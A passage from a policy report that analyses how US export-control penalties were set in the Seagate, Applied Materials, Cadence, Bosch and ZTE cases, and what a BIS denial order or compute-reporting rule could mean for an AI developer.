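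BIS did not publish its calculation of the penalty. Neither the order nor the charging letter mentions a base penalty, a finding that the case was egregious, or the weight of any aggravating or mitigating factor. Neither credits Seagate with a voluntary self-disclosure. In its announcement of the settlement, *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales. The estimated profit was therefore below $150 million, or less than 14 percent of the sales.

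Under the guidelines in force at the time, the more likely explanation for the $300 million penalty is that BIS found the case egregious, or at least threatened to during negotiations. The base penalty for a non-egregious case could not have exceeded $107.3 million, and would have been lower because many of the small sales fell into lower penalty bands. Aggravating factors would have had to almost triple even that maximum. The base penalty for an egregious case could have been as high as $2.24 billion, so BIS could have reached $300 million without any such increase.

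BIS probably started from a base below the full $2.24 billion. The old guidelines generally limited reductions to 75 percent, so a final fine of $300 million implies a base of at most $1.2 billion, and less if Seagate received a smaller reduction.

Outside lawyers could only guess at what influenced the amount. Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* (2023) cited the growth in sales after Seagate's rivals had withdrawn, the long-term supply agreement and the supplier's notice. Goren and Koehler cited much the same facts. Their explanations are plausible, and the facts all fit the aggravating factors in the guidelines, but another company could not use them to work out what it would pay for similar conduct.

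Under the 2024 guidelines, BIS could have set a base penalty of up to $1.1 billion even without finding the case egregious, or up to about $550 million if Seagate had disclosed the sales itself. The $300 million fine is well below both amounts.

### A record fine or a large discount

BIS presented its record fine as a severe punishment, and in the agency's announcement Axelrod called the settlement a "clarion call" for companies to comply. Paul, Weiss noted that ZTE's combined settlement with several agencies in 2017 was larger, at $1.19 billion. Still, by BIS's estimate, Seagate's fine was more than twice its profit on the illegal sales. Seagate also had to admit the conduct and spend five years under threat of a denial order.

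The fine looks much more lenient next to the statutory maximum. It was about 13 percent of what BIS could have sought, even though Seagate had kept selling for eight months after its supplier's warning. BIS also gave Seagate more than five years to pay. BIS later showed that it was willing to impose the maximum when it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials the full amount.

How much Seagate saves by paying in instalments depends on whether it owes interest. Under the order, the penalty "accrues interest" under the Debt Collection Act, on terms in an attached notice, which the published file does not include. It is therefore unclear whether Seagate owes interest on the whole unpaid balance or only on late payments. The instalments add up to exactly $300 million, so any interest would be extra. If Seagate owes no interest on payments made on time, the instalments were worth about $261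 million on the day of the order, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. If it pays interest at about that rate, the delay saves it nothing. Even the lower figure is at least $111 million more than BIS's estimate of the profit.

The profit estimate is harder to assess because BIS did not explain it. Companies normally subtract a share of overheads when calculating net profit, including overheads they would have to pay anyway, so the sales to Huawei may have been worth more to Seagate than their net profit. But Seagate was short of drives and diverted some from another customer. It could presumably have sold part of Huawei's supply elsewhere, which would reduce its gain from breaking the rules.

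A fine of twice the profit is also a weak deterrent if a company thinks BIS has less than a one in two chance of catching it, because the company still expects to come out ahead. This was less of a problem with Seagate, which had said publicly that it saw no obstacle to supplying Huawei. Deterring a company that could hide its violations would take a larger multiple of the profit.

Comparing the penalty with profit is still a better way to judge its severity than comparing it with the maximum. The maximum depends only on the value of the sales, so it would have been the same $2.24 billion if Seagate had understood the rule and smuggled the drives. A company that misread a complicated new rule should pay less than a smuggler. That justifies a large discount for the sales before January 2021 but a much smaller one for the $849 million in sales that followed. BIS did not say whether it treated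 the two periods differently.

### Since the settlement

By early December 2026, 13 of the 20 instalments, worth $195 million, had fallen due. Seagate's *Fiscal Q4 2026 Highlights*, published that July, still listed the company's ability to make the quarterly payments among its forward-looking statements, which suggests that the instalment plan was still running. The $60 million Seagate owes each year is now less than 2 percent of its annual profit. It earned $3.18 billion on revenue of $12.2 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to the Associated Press' *Seagate Fiscal Q4 Earnings Snapshot* (2026).

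The settlement also led shareholders to sue the parent company, its chief executive and its chief financial officer, starting in July 2023. They alleged that the defendants had inflated the share price by concealing the illegal sales. The judge dismissed the first complaint in August 2024 but allowed part of an amended complaint to proceed in May 2025. A year later the two sides agreed to settle for $175 million. Stempel (2026) reported that Seagate had set aside $105 million and expected its insurers to pay the other $70 million. The law firm Kessler Topaz's case page, *Seagate Technology Holdings plc (NASDAQ: STX) Securities Fraud Class Action*, lists the shareholder settlement as awaiting court approval.

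In the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), filed by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann and the other lawyers in the case, the defendants deny any wrongdoing and maintain that they complied with all applicable laws. This is hard to reconcile with the admission to BIS. Under the BIS agreement, Seagate can take legal positions in lawsuits that do not involve the Commerce Department only if they are consistent with the admission. The company could point out that two subsidiaries made the admission, while the shareholders sued the parent, and that the suit was about what investors were told.

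The fine and Seagate's own share of the shareholder settlement total $405 million, which is 37 percent of the sales and at least 2.7 times the profit BIS estimated. The penalty formula did not directly determine the additional $105 million, which Seagate faced because it had public shareholders who could sue when its share price fell.

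## Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch: how later fines compare

Seagate paid a penalty of 27 cents for every dollar of its illegal sales. In three later settlements, also over exports to Chinese parties on the Entity List, the companies paid more per dollar of sales, in one case nearly eight times as much.

| | Applied Materials (February 2026) | Cadence (July 2025) | Bosch (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
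| Value of the exports | $126,250,150 | $45,305,317 | $72,369,361 |
| Violations | 56 | 61 | 109 |
| BIS fine | $252,500,300 | $95,312,000 | $36,184,680 |
| Fine divided by value | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Statutory maximum | $252.5 million | about $100.3 million | about $160.3 million |
| Fine as a share of the maximum | 100% | 95% | 23% |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | None apparent | None apparent | Yes |

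The maximums for Cadence and Bosch come from adding up BIS's schedules of violations, with each violation counted at the fixed cap or twice its value, whichever is greater. All three companies admitted the conduct. BIS did not explain in any of the orders how it chose the amount, but the amounts fit the penalty formula closely enough to infer much of its reasoning.

### Applied Materials and the Korean route

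Applied Materials makes equipment for chip factories, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It used to build the core modules of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship them straight to customers. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was one of the largest. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how Applied Materials kept supplying SMIC after it needed a licence.

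On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials in an individual letter that the company needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including this equipment, because of the risk of military use in China. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

Applied Materials had been preparing for restrictions since the spring. Under a process it called "dual-build", it would start building the modules in Gloucester after SMIC placed an order. It would then send the half-built modules and the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test them and ship them to China. The day after BIS's letter, a managing director told staff that they needed to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The first shipment left in March 2021. Other customers' equipment still came from Gloucester, and some of SMIC's modules sat in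 storage in Korea before going on to China unchanged.

While Applied Materials was setting up the Korean route, it was also asking BIS for licences to ship the same equipment directly. It therefore knew that direct shipments needed a licence, and believed that the work in Korea meant it didn't need one for the Korean route.

That belief rested on the "substantial transformation" test, which customs officials use to decide where a product comes from. Broadly, a product comes from the country where its materials last became a new and different article. Applied Materials' trade staff drew up a checklist based on this test that heavily emphasised the hours of labour performed in Korea. If a shipment passed, they manually overrode the automatic block on orders from SMIC. They reasoned that the equipment was now Korean, and that foreign-made goods are generally exempt from the EAR if controlled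 American content makes up no more than 25 percent of them.

BIS rejected the first step. The phrase "substantial transformation" does not appear in the EAR, which cover American-origin items wherever they are. Applied Materials had begun production in the United States for a particular Chinese customer and had typically sent all the parts needed to finish the job from Gloucester. BIS concluded that assembling and testing those parts in Korea did not create a foreign-made item, so the 25 percent exemption did not apply and the hours of labour were irrelevant.

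The law firm ArentFox Schiff reasonably objected, in *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test*, that BIS had rejected the customs test without supplying a clear replacement. BIS based its conclusion on the fact that "little or no" foreign content had reached Korea from outside the United States, so a manufacturer that combines an American subassembly with a large share of Japanese parts still doesn't know how much foreign content would be enough. But Applied Materials was not a close case, and the company could have asked BIS about the Korean route while its licence applications were pending.

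BIS charged 54 completed reexports, worth $118,450,150, and two attempts, worth $3.9 million each. It counted the attempts at full value, so they account for $15.6 million of the fine even though neither delivered equipment to SMIC.

Applied Materials had 30 days to pay the full fine. BIS's order also requires it to complete two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027, with reports due in July 2027 and July 2028. Press accounts disagree about the audits, and BIS's announcement mentions only "multiple audits" and annual certifications. BIS also imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it. The suspension runs until February 2029, so BIS can still threaten to activate the denial order if the last audit is late.

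Applied Materials paid the maximum fine even though several facts could have counted in its favour under the guidelines. BIS repeatedly described the company's reading of the rules as a misunderstanding. The company had a compliance programme and had applied for more than 1,100 licences, and BIS said that the staff and executives responsible no longer worked there. Lawyers writing on Mondaq called the maximum fine uncommon, because most settlements are below the maximum, often far below.

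Applied Materials' response to the BIS letter explains its high ratio of fine to illegal sales better than the scale of its shipments, which Kharon, a research firm, pointed to. Seagate's illegal sales were almost nine times as large, yet its ratio was lower. BIS had told Applied Materials directly that it needed a licence, and the company then built a separate production process for that one customer, with the commitment of its senior executives.

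Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum fine, apparently with no discount for settling. Had it refused, BIS could have brought further charges in litigation, and could have sought an immediate denial order against the company, which earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad. The fine was about 1 percent of its 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion, and losing access to foreign customers would have cost it far more.

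### Cadence and the military university

Cadence sells software, hardware and ready-made designs for creating chips. Between 2015 and 2020, its Chinese subsidiary supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, CSCC was another name for the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive activities.

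The evidence of knowledge is stronger than in the other two cases. A few months after the listing, an employee in China warned colleagues to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". The customer's registered address did not exist, but closely resembled one on the university campus. Cadence's technicians went to the campus to work on the equipment, and one described it as a "military based campus". The information also went beyond the subsidiary. In 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told another executive that CSCC made chips for a Chinese supercomputer, and the subsidiary went on to make more than $43 million in sales to CSCC.

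Cadence's American lawyers found the warning signs in September 2020 and stopped the exports. The company then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". It transferred software and designs before an internal review stopped the process.

Fifty-six of the 61 violations were exports with a stated value. They include 22 loans of hardware and software, which BIS valued at $9.9 million, so an export can have a transaction value even if it is not a sale.

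BIS left the value column blank for the other five violations. Two concern the transfer to Phytium, and three concern software downloads by Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron after BIS had listed those companies. BIS treated each company's downloads as one violation, even though Mikron's spanned almost two years. It also assigned no value to the Phytium transfer, although the same schedule lists more than $13 million of software and designs supplied to CSCC. Because there is no value to double, the maximum penalty for each of the five is the fixed cap. Together they add less than $1.9 million to Cadence's maximum of $100.3 million.

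The fixed cap also meant the fine could exceed twice the value of the exports. Another 28 exports were small enough that the cap was more than double their price. They were worth $1.3 million in total, but they and the five unpriced violations add about $12.4 million to the maximum. The effect is larger for very small sales. Arnold & Porter (2026) reported that Coastal, which had sold $400,088 of brushes and related products to two SMIC subsidiaries, settled for $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the sales. BIS suspended that fine for a year because Coastal had limited ability to pay.

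Cadence's fine is within $600 of 95 percent of the statutory maximum, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. BIS appears to have added up the maximum for all 61 violations, taken off 5 percent and rounded down to the nearest thousand dollars. The 5 percent discount doesn't come from the guidelines, because BIS had removed their fixed percentages the year before.

Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* puts the criminal penalties at nearly $118 million, for a total of about $213 million with the BIS fine. Cadence owes less than that because both agencies suspended part of their penalties (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). BIS required $47,656,000 within 30 days and suspended the other half, which it would count as paid once Cadence paid the criminal penalty. If Cadence defaults on the criminal penalty, the suspended half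 is due immediately.

The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) gives the combined total, including forfeiture, as just over $140.6 million, so about $93 million of that comes from the criminal case. The total is 3.1 times the value of the exports, the highest ratio of the three settlements. According to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*, Cadence got a reduction of only 20 percent because it had not cooperated fully.

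### Bosch and the missed warnings

Bosch broke the same rule as Seagate over a longer period. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its German subsidiaries sent Huawei foreign-made goods that needed an American licence because of the equipment used to make or test them. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) lists 103 shipments of motion and pressure sensors, worth $70.4 million, and six sales of automotive software and updates, worth $1.9 million. The sensors are used in phones, watches and cars.

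The trouble began on 25 August 2020, eight days after BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule, when a compliance employee in Germany emailed the sensor subsidiary's managers that products with less than 25 percent American content were generally unaffected. The employee had confused that rule with the 25 percent exemption, which depends on what is inside a product, not on the equipment used to make it. For the software, compliance staff also wrongly advised that the rule covered only physical goods.

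Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of the period its American team had one person working mainly on US export controls and another helping part-time. Several people outside the sensor subsidiary gave it a chance to correct the error:

- In September 2020 a supplier that assembled and tested its chips warned, twice, that it should assume the rule applied.
- The same month, a compliance officer in the United States sent detailed questions about its production equipment. A senior manager replied that the products were unaffected and that the team was too busy with the chip shortage.
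- In February 2021 the maker of one of its key machines asked for a written assurance that the machine would not be used for Huawei's products. A compliance employee correctly explained what this meant. The senior manager then forwarded the old email, and the factory's staff signed.
- In June 2023 a prospective supplier refused to let its chips go to Huawei, cited the rule, and told the subsidiary about Seagate's $300 million fine. A compliance employee dismissed this as the supplier's "internal policy".

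BIS's schedule lists 41 further violations from July 2023 onwards, worth about $48 million, so two-thirds of the illegal exports by value came after the subsidiary had heard about Seagate. BIS hoped that Seagate's penalty would push other companies to comply, but a large fine can't deter managers who have convinced themselves that the rule doesn't apply to them.

Bosch eventually investigated, and it disclosed the violations to BIS and the Justice Department before the investigation was finished. In a letter to Bosch's lawyers, the Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute. It cited the timely disclosure, Bosch's cooperation, the improvements to its compliance programme (including 66 new staff) and the adequacy of the BIS fine. Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not wilful, and a violation of ECRA is a crime only if it is wilful. The letter does not protect individual employees,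 and prosecutors can reopen the case if new information changes their assessment.

In return, Bosch had to give up its pre-tax profit on the sales, which the two sides put at $11,430,098. The agencies again avoided penalizing a company twice for the same conduct. Prosecutors counted $7,829,069 of the BIS fine towards this amount, leaving $3,601,029 to pay, and BIS credited that payment towards its own fine. Bosch's total bill therefore stayed at $36,184,680, or 3.2 times the profit.

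BIS did not require audits or impose a suspended denial order. If Bosch failed to pay on time, BIS could deny its export privileges for a year. Holland & Knight (2026) still considered the fine significant for a violation that was not wilful. They quoted David Peters, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who called the settlement both a warning and "an example of the benefits of voluntary self-disclosure".

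Bosch's fine is exactly half the value of the exports. That is the highest base penalty the guidelines allow for a non-egregious violation that the company disclosed, so BIS almost certainly classified the case that way. Before the 2024 changes, which removed the $125,000 cap on each such violation, the base penalty for the same 109 violations would have been about $7.6 million. The new formula made it almost five times as large. Under the old one, Bosch could have disclosed the violations, paid the BIS fine and still kept some of its profit on the sales.

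### How far the formula explains the fines

Each fine is at or near the top of a range in BIS's base penalty matrix. Applied Materials paid the highest base penalty for an egregious, undisclosed case, and Cadence paid 95 percent of the maximum for its own case in the same category. Bosch paid the highest base penalty for a non-egregious, disclosed case. BIS could have reached the same totals in other ways. For Applied Materials, it could have started from a non-egregious base of $126 million and doubled it for aggravating factors. But it is simpler to explain all three fines by assuming that BIS started at or near the top of the range.

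On that reading, the findings on disclosure and egregiousness account for most of the difference between Applied Materials and Bosch. If Bosch had not disclosed, its highest base penalty would have doubled to $72.4 million. If it had disclosed but BIS had found the case egregious, the maximum would have been about $80 million. If it had not disclosed and BIS had found the case egregious, Bosch would have faced up to $160.3 million.

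It is usually easy to establish whether a company disclosed a violation, but deciding whether a case is egregious takes judgement, and comparing these two companies shows how much discretion that gives BIS. Both misread the rules and had warnings, though Bosch had more of them over a longer period. A manager who dismisses questions about production equipment because the team is busy could fairly be called reckless, and recklessness can make a case egregious.

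There are still good reasons to treat Applied Materials more harshly. Its warning came from BIS, and it responded by designing a way to keep shipping. It was also sending chipmaking equipment to a company that BIS had linked to China's military, which threatens the purpose of the controls more than sending motion sensors for phones does. Under the guidelines, BIS considers both culpability and harm, which justifies a higher ratio for Applied Materials, though not necessarily one four times as high.

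Cadence received a slightly smaller fine relative to the maximum than Applied Materials did, although its staff knew far more about what they were doing. This seems to conflict with this explanation, but the criminal case accounts for most of the difference. Counting both agencies, Cadence paid 3.1 times the value of its exports, Applied Materials 2.0 times and Bosch half, which is the order one would expect from the seriousness of the conduct.

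The mitigating factors, by contrast, seem to have had very little effect on the amount. Bosch's cooperation and its 66 new compliance staff helped persuade prosecutors to drop the case, but BIS still charged the full half of the value, though the guidelines allowed less. Any bargaining over the amount was therefore probably more about which category the case belonged in, or how to share the money with prosecutors, than about small adjustments within a category.

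The formula doesn't explain Seagate's fine. Much like Applied Materials, Seagate got no credit for disclosure and kept selling after a specific warning, but it paid only 13 percent of its maximum. The 2024 changes don't account for the difference, since they didn't alter the formula for egregious cases. At Applied Materials' ratio, Seagate would have owed $2.2 billion. BIS may have doubted that it could collect that much or defend the fine before a judge. It has also been stricter since the Commerce Secretary promised higher fines in 2025. Either way, companies with the same facts could have received very different fines under the same formula, depending on when they settled and how large their exposure was.

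### Raising the maximum

Thirteen days after BIS announced the Applied Materials settlement, its head of enforcement told Congress that ECRA's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" or to make companies take compliance seriously (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He argued that the maximum was too low, contrasting the fixed cap of about $374,000 with the law on arms exports, which allows about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction.

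That comparison supports only the part of the case that concerns small sales and violations with no sale price. For any sale above $600,000, ECRA's doubling rule already allows a fine of more than $1.2 million, so the arms figure does not support a higher multiple.

Applied Materials feared losing $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue from implanters, and estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. The largest fine BIS could impose was about a quarter of that $1 billion. A company that compared those sums might decide to keep the customer and risk the fine, particularly if it thought BIS was unlikely to find out.

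For an ordinary sale, however, the existing maximum fine of twice the sale's value is already severe. Bosch's pre-tax profit was about 16 percent of its sales. At that margin, the maximum fine makes an illegal sale unprofitable on average if the seller has more than about an 8 percent chance of paying it. A fine of four times the value would lower that threshold to about 4 percent, and a fine of half the value, which is what Bosch paid, would raise it to about 32 percent. BIS could therefore deter more illegal sales by imposing fines close to the current maximum more often, although that would not deter sales to a customer worth $1 billion a year.

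The proposed ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise both limits, from $300,000 to $1.2 million and from twice the value of the transaction to four times. Keith Self and Michael McCaul introduced the bill in the House as *H.R. 5853* in October 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. The Senate version is S. 4883. In September 2026, CSIS still described legislation to raise the penalties as pending. Congress passed ECRA as part of an annual defence bill and could pass this amendment the same way.

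The higher limits would apply only to violations committed after the bill became law. If they had applied to the three settlements, the maximum for Applied Materials would have been $505,000,600. Cadence's would have risen from about $100 million to about $216 million, and Bosch's from about $160 million to about $351 million. Both maximums would have more than doubled because the fixed cap, which matters for the companies' many small exports, would rise more steeply than the multiple.

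A higher maximum might not have changed what Bosch paid, because the base penalty in a non-egregious case does not depend on the maximum. Unless BIS also rewrote the guidelines, the bill would mainly affect egregious cases. For an egregious violation with no price, as the five in Cadence's schedule may have been, the maximum penalty would rise from $374,474 to $1.2 million.

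## ZTE: a denial order triggered by false statements

A large company could easily afford the fine for a violation with no transaction value, even if Congress raised the fixed cap to $1.2 million. A denial order can hurt such a company far more by cutting it off from trade. In April 2018 BIS imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. BIS acted because ZTE had falsely told the agency that it had disciplined employees, not because of a new illegal shipment.

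### What a denial order forbids

BIS's standard terms first bar the denied company from taking part, directly or indirectly, in any deal involving an item covered by the EAR that has left or will leave the United States, or in anything else the EAR regulate. The company may not apply for a licence, or negotiate over, buy, receive, use, sell, store, transport or finance such items. It also may not benefit from a transaction between other people.

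The order also binds everyone else, anywhere in the world. Nobody may:

- export or reexport any item subject to the EAR to the company, or transfer one to it within a foreign country;
- help it acquire ownership, possession or control of an item that has left or will leave the United States, for example by lending it money;
- acquire from it an item that has been exported from the United States;
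- obtain an item from it inside the United States while knowing, or having reason to know, that the item will go abroad;
- install, maintain, repair, modify or test its exported American equipment, or use such equipment to service anything else it owns.

Denial orders cover even ordinary goods that anyone else could export without a licence. Breaking a denial order is an offence in itself, so a bank or supplier that helps a denied company risks its own penalty. If BIS thinks the company might trade through an affiliate, it can extend the order to the affiliate after giving the affiliate notice and a chance to object.

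BIS can also issue a narrower order, limited to certain products, destinations or customers. It can permit specific dealings with a denied company on written request, but *Export administration regulations*, a BIS rule amendment, describes such permission as exceptional.

Each order states how long it lasts. Applied Materials' suspended order was for three years, Seagate's for five and ZTE's first one for seven. BIS can also cut off a company's trade in two other ways.

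| | Denial order | Temporary denial order | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punish a violation | Prevent an imminent violation | Restrict supply to a risky foreign party |
| Who can be subject to it | Any company or person | Any company or person | Foreign parties |
| Effect | Bars trade in both directions | Usually the same | Requires a licence to supply specified items |
| Length | Set in each order | Up to 180 days, renewable | Until officials remove the party |

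The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company. Under BIS's procedural rules, a violation can count as "imminent" because it is likely, even if its timing is unknown. BIS can show this by pointing to a past violation that was deliberate or covert, but not to one that was merely technical or negligent. The company can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal. If violations are repeated or continuing, BIS can renew the order for up to a year at a time.

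The Entity List is milder than a denial order because suppliers can still apply for licences. The law firm Foley Hoag told clients that the order against ZTE removed that option. ZTE had already been on the Entity List. According to a client note on JD Supra, the listing required suppliers to get a licence for every item subject to the EAR, but BIS suspended that requirement in March 2016 with a temporary general licence.

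BIS can activate a suspended denial order much more easily than it can impose a new one on a company that objects. The company can contest a new order before an administrative law judge. To activate a suspended order, BIS only has to show the official who signed the settlement that the company broke one of the settlement's conditions. That official must notify the company, but decides how much opportunity the company gets to respond.

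### The March 2017 settlement

ZTE had built telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment and shipped equipment to North Korea. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) describes a 2011 memorandum in which ZTE's legal department explained how to evade export controls. The chief executive at the time approved it.

ZTE admitted 380 violations, 96 of which concerned its efforts to obstruct the investigation. It falsely told federal agents that it had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012, and it used outside lawyers who unknowingly passed on false statements. In early 2016 it set up a "Contract Data Induction Team" to destroy or alter records of its later business with Iran. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for breaking it.

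BIS approved the settlement on 23 March 2017. Its *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd* imposed a $661 million fine. ZTE had to pay $361 million within 60 days, and BIS suspended the other $300 million for seven years. ZTE also owed $430,488,798 in a criminal case and $100,871,266 to the Treasury's sanctions office, for a total of $1.19 billion, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) called a record. Excluding the suspended amount, ZTE paid $892 million.

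BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on conditions much broader than Seagate's, which cover only payments and audits. ZTE had to avoid further violations of the export rules, submit six audits and truthfully disclose any facts BIS requested, except legally privileged material and Chinese state secrets.

The ZTE ban began and ended before ECRA existed. BIS had issued its regulations under the Export Administration Act of 1979. That act lapsed in August 2001, but successive presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. According to BIS's Seagate order, the president signed ECRA on 13 August 2018, and the new law preserved the existing regulations. The ZTE case is still a good guide to current practice because the standard terms of denial orders have hardly changed. The main difference is that they now also mention transfers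 within a foreign country.

### The false letters

On 30 November 2016, during the investigation, ZTE wrote to the American government about how it was disciplining the employees involved. On 20 July 2017, four months into its probation, it wrote again to say that it had carried out the measures against nine named people. Three of the nine had belonged to the team that destroyed records. Together, the two letters covered 39 employees.

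On 2 February 2018 BIS asked for details of each person's position, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that much of what it had written was false. It did not send the letters of reprimand it had described in 2016 until about a month after BIS's request. It had also said it would cut bonuses for 2016, yet all but one of the relevant employees had received theirs.

ZTE's lawyers told BIS about the false statements by telephone on 6 March. BIS proposed activating the denial order a week later, and ZTE replied within three days. It asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid reprimanding staff and cutting their bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait until ZTE had finished an internal investigation.

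ZTE's question about motive was reasonable, but BIS did not have to prove a motive. BIS replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the earlier investigation, and that further inquiry could not make the statements true. On 15 April 2018 it activated the whole denial order, to run until 13 March 2025. It did not activate the suspended $300 million fine, reasoning that another fine was unlikely to reform a company that had lied after paying $892 million.

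BIS relied on two kinds of misconduct to justify the denial order. The first was a false statement made during the probation, in the July 2017 letter. The second was a failure to send the government required information, namely a correction to the November 2016 letter. That letter came before the settlement, but BIS treats statements as continuing in effect, so ZTE had a duty to correct it in writing. BIS found that ZTE did not begin to do so until 8 March 2018, almost a year after the probation started.

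Of the main BIS cases, ZTE's false statements in two letters are the most similar to a missing or false compute report. Neither letter concerned a new export or had a transaction value. If BIS could have punished the letters only with fines, the maximum total at today's fixed cap would have been $748,948.

ZTE had admitted hundreds of violations and agreed to a suspended denial order before BIS caught it lying about employee discipline, but an AI developer that missed its first compute report would probably have no such order to activate. If compute reporting were part of the EAR, BIS could resolve a first, non-egregious failure with a suspended denial order that had accurate reporting as one of its conditions. A second failure would then expose the company to the same quick procedure that BIS used against ZTE.

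### The shutdown and the new deal

ZTE depended on American suppliers for 25 to 30 percent of its components, according to Fortune (2017), and spent about $2.6 billion a year with these suppliers, which included Qualcomm, Microsoft and Intel. On 9 May 2018, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

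Four days later President Trump overruled the Commerce Department. In a tweet reproduced in Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement*, he wrote that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business and that too many Chinese jobs had been lost. IR Global's *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine* reports that the Chinese government had asked for relief during trade talks. Trump also argued that the ban hurt American companies that sold parts to ZTE.

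ZTE and BIS signed a replacement deal on 7 June, and BIS approved it the next day. BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* raised the total BIS fine to $1.761 billion, in three parts:

- $361 million that ZTE had already paid;
- $1 billion due within 60 days;
- $400 million to be held in escrow at an American bank for ten years, which BIS can take if ZTE breaks the terms.

The agreement does not explain how BIS set these amounts. ZTE also had to replace the boards of both companies in the settlement within 30 days, and dismiss every leader ranked senior vice president or above. It had to tell BIS how much of the company the Chinese government owned or controlled.

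BIS chose an outside "special compliance coordinator" to oversee ZTE for ten years at ZTE's expense, with an expected staff of at least six. The coordinator reports to BIS as well as to ZTE's chief executive and board, and has access to any personnel, records or facilities relevant to compliance, except legally privileged material. In announcing its choice, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) described this access as unprecedented. The number of audits rose from six to nine.

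The deal included a new ten-year denial order, which BIS again suspended. If ZTE breaks a condition before June 2028, BIS can impose a full ten-year ban from that date, and ZTE has given up any right to appeal.

BIS ended the ban on 13 July 2018, 89 days into a planned seven years, after ZTE had paid the $1 billion and funded the escrow account. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) bears the name of Richard Majauskas, the acting Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who had also approved both settlements and activated the ban.

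ZTE lost 6.98 billion yuan ($1.04 billion) in 2018, after a profit of 4.6 billion yuan the year before, and closed nine subsidiaries, according to Caixin Global's *Clash With Washington Drove ZTE $1 Billion Into the Red Last Year* (2019). The new penalty accounts for $1 billion to $1.4 billion of that swing of about $1.7 billion, depending on whether ZTE recorded the escrow money as a cost. The ban and everything else that changed that year account for the remaining $300 million to $700 million, roughly. ZTE probably lost less from the ban than it paid to end it, but only because the ban was so short.

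### Power and politics

The ZTE case shows that a denial order can halt the operations of a large company that depends on American parts. The threat of a long ban also gave BIS enough leverage to obtain $1 billion and new management over violations that had no dollar value. No fine in the other main cases gave BIS comparable control over how a company was run.

The ZTE case also shows that a president can reverse a denial order for reasons unrelated to the violation. BIS had given detailed reasons for the order, and ZTE had not shown that any of them was wrong. Trump's main arguments for reversing it concerned jobs in China, American suppliers and relations with Xi.

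Members of Congress attacked the deal. According to The Express Tribune, they cited intelligence warnings that ZTE threatened national security, and senators added an amendment to a defence bill that would have blocked the settlement. The amendment did not become law, but the final defence act, which Trump signed in August, included ECRA, which gave BIS its current powers.

When the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced that the ban had ended, it quoted Wilbur Ross, then the Commerce Secretary, as saying that the suspended order, the escrow and the compliance team would together protect national security. The new terms were harsher than those of 2017. But BIS had concluded in April that ZTE could not be trusted even under threat of a denial order, and the June deal relied largely on another such threat.

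A company deciding whether to file a truthful report would have to weigh the damage a ban could do and the chance that the government would keep it in place. ZTE's experience suggests that a company whose closure would hurt many workers and suppliers has a good chance of negotiating an end to the ban. Filing a false report would still be a serious risk for such a company, because ZTE resumed business only after paying a large penalty and accepting a decade of supervision.

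### What a denial order would do to an AI company

BIS cannot put an American AI developer or cloud provider on the Entity List, but it can issue a denial order against one. The effect would be very different from that on ZTE. American suppliers' shipments of components to ZTE in China were exports, but an American developer can buy the same components at home without anyone exporting them. The damage would therefore depend on how much of the developer's business crosses the border.

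The denied company could not send foreign customers any software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that are subject to the EAR. It is less clear whether the company could keep answering foreign users' questions from servers in the United States, since those users receive the model's output and not the model. A cloud provider that rents out advanced chips would be at greater risk, because BIS's November 2026 rule extended its chip controls to remote access. Where that rule applies, BIS could treat the rental as subject to the EAR and therefore forbidden to a denied company.

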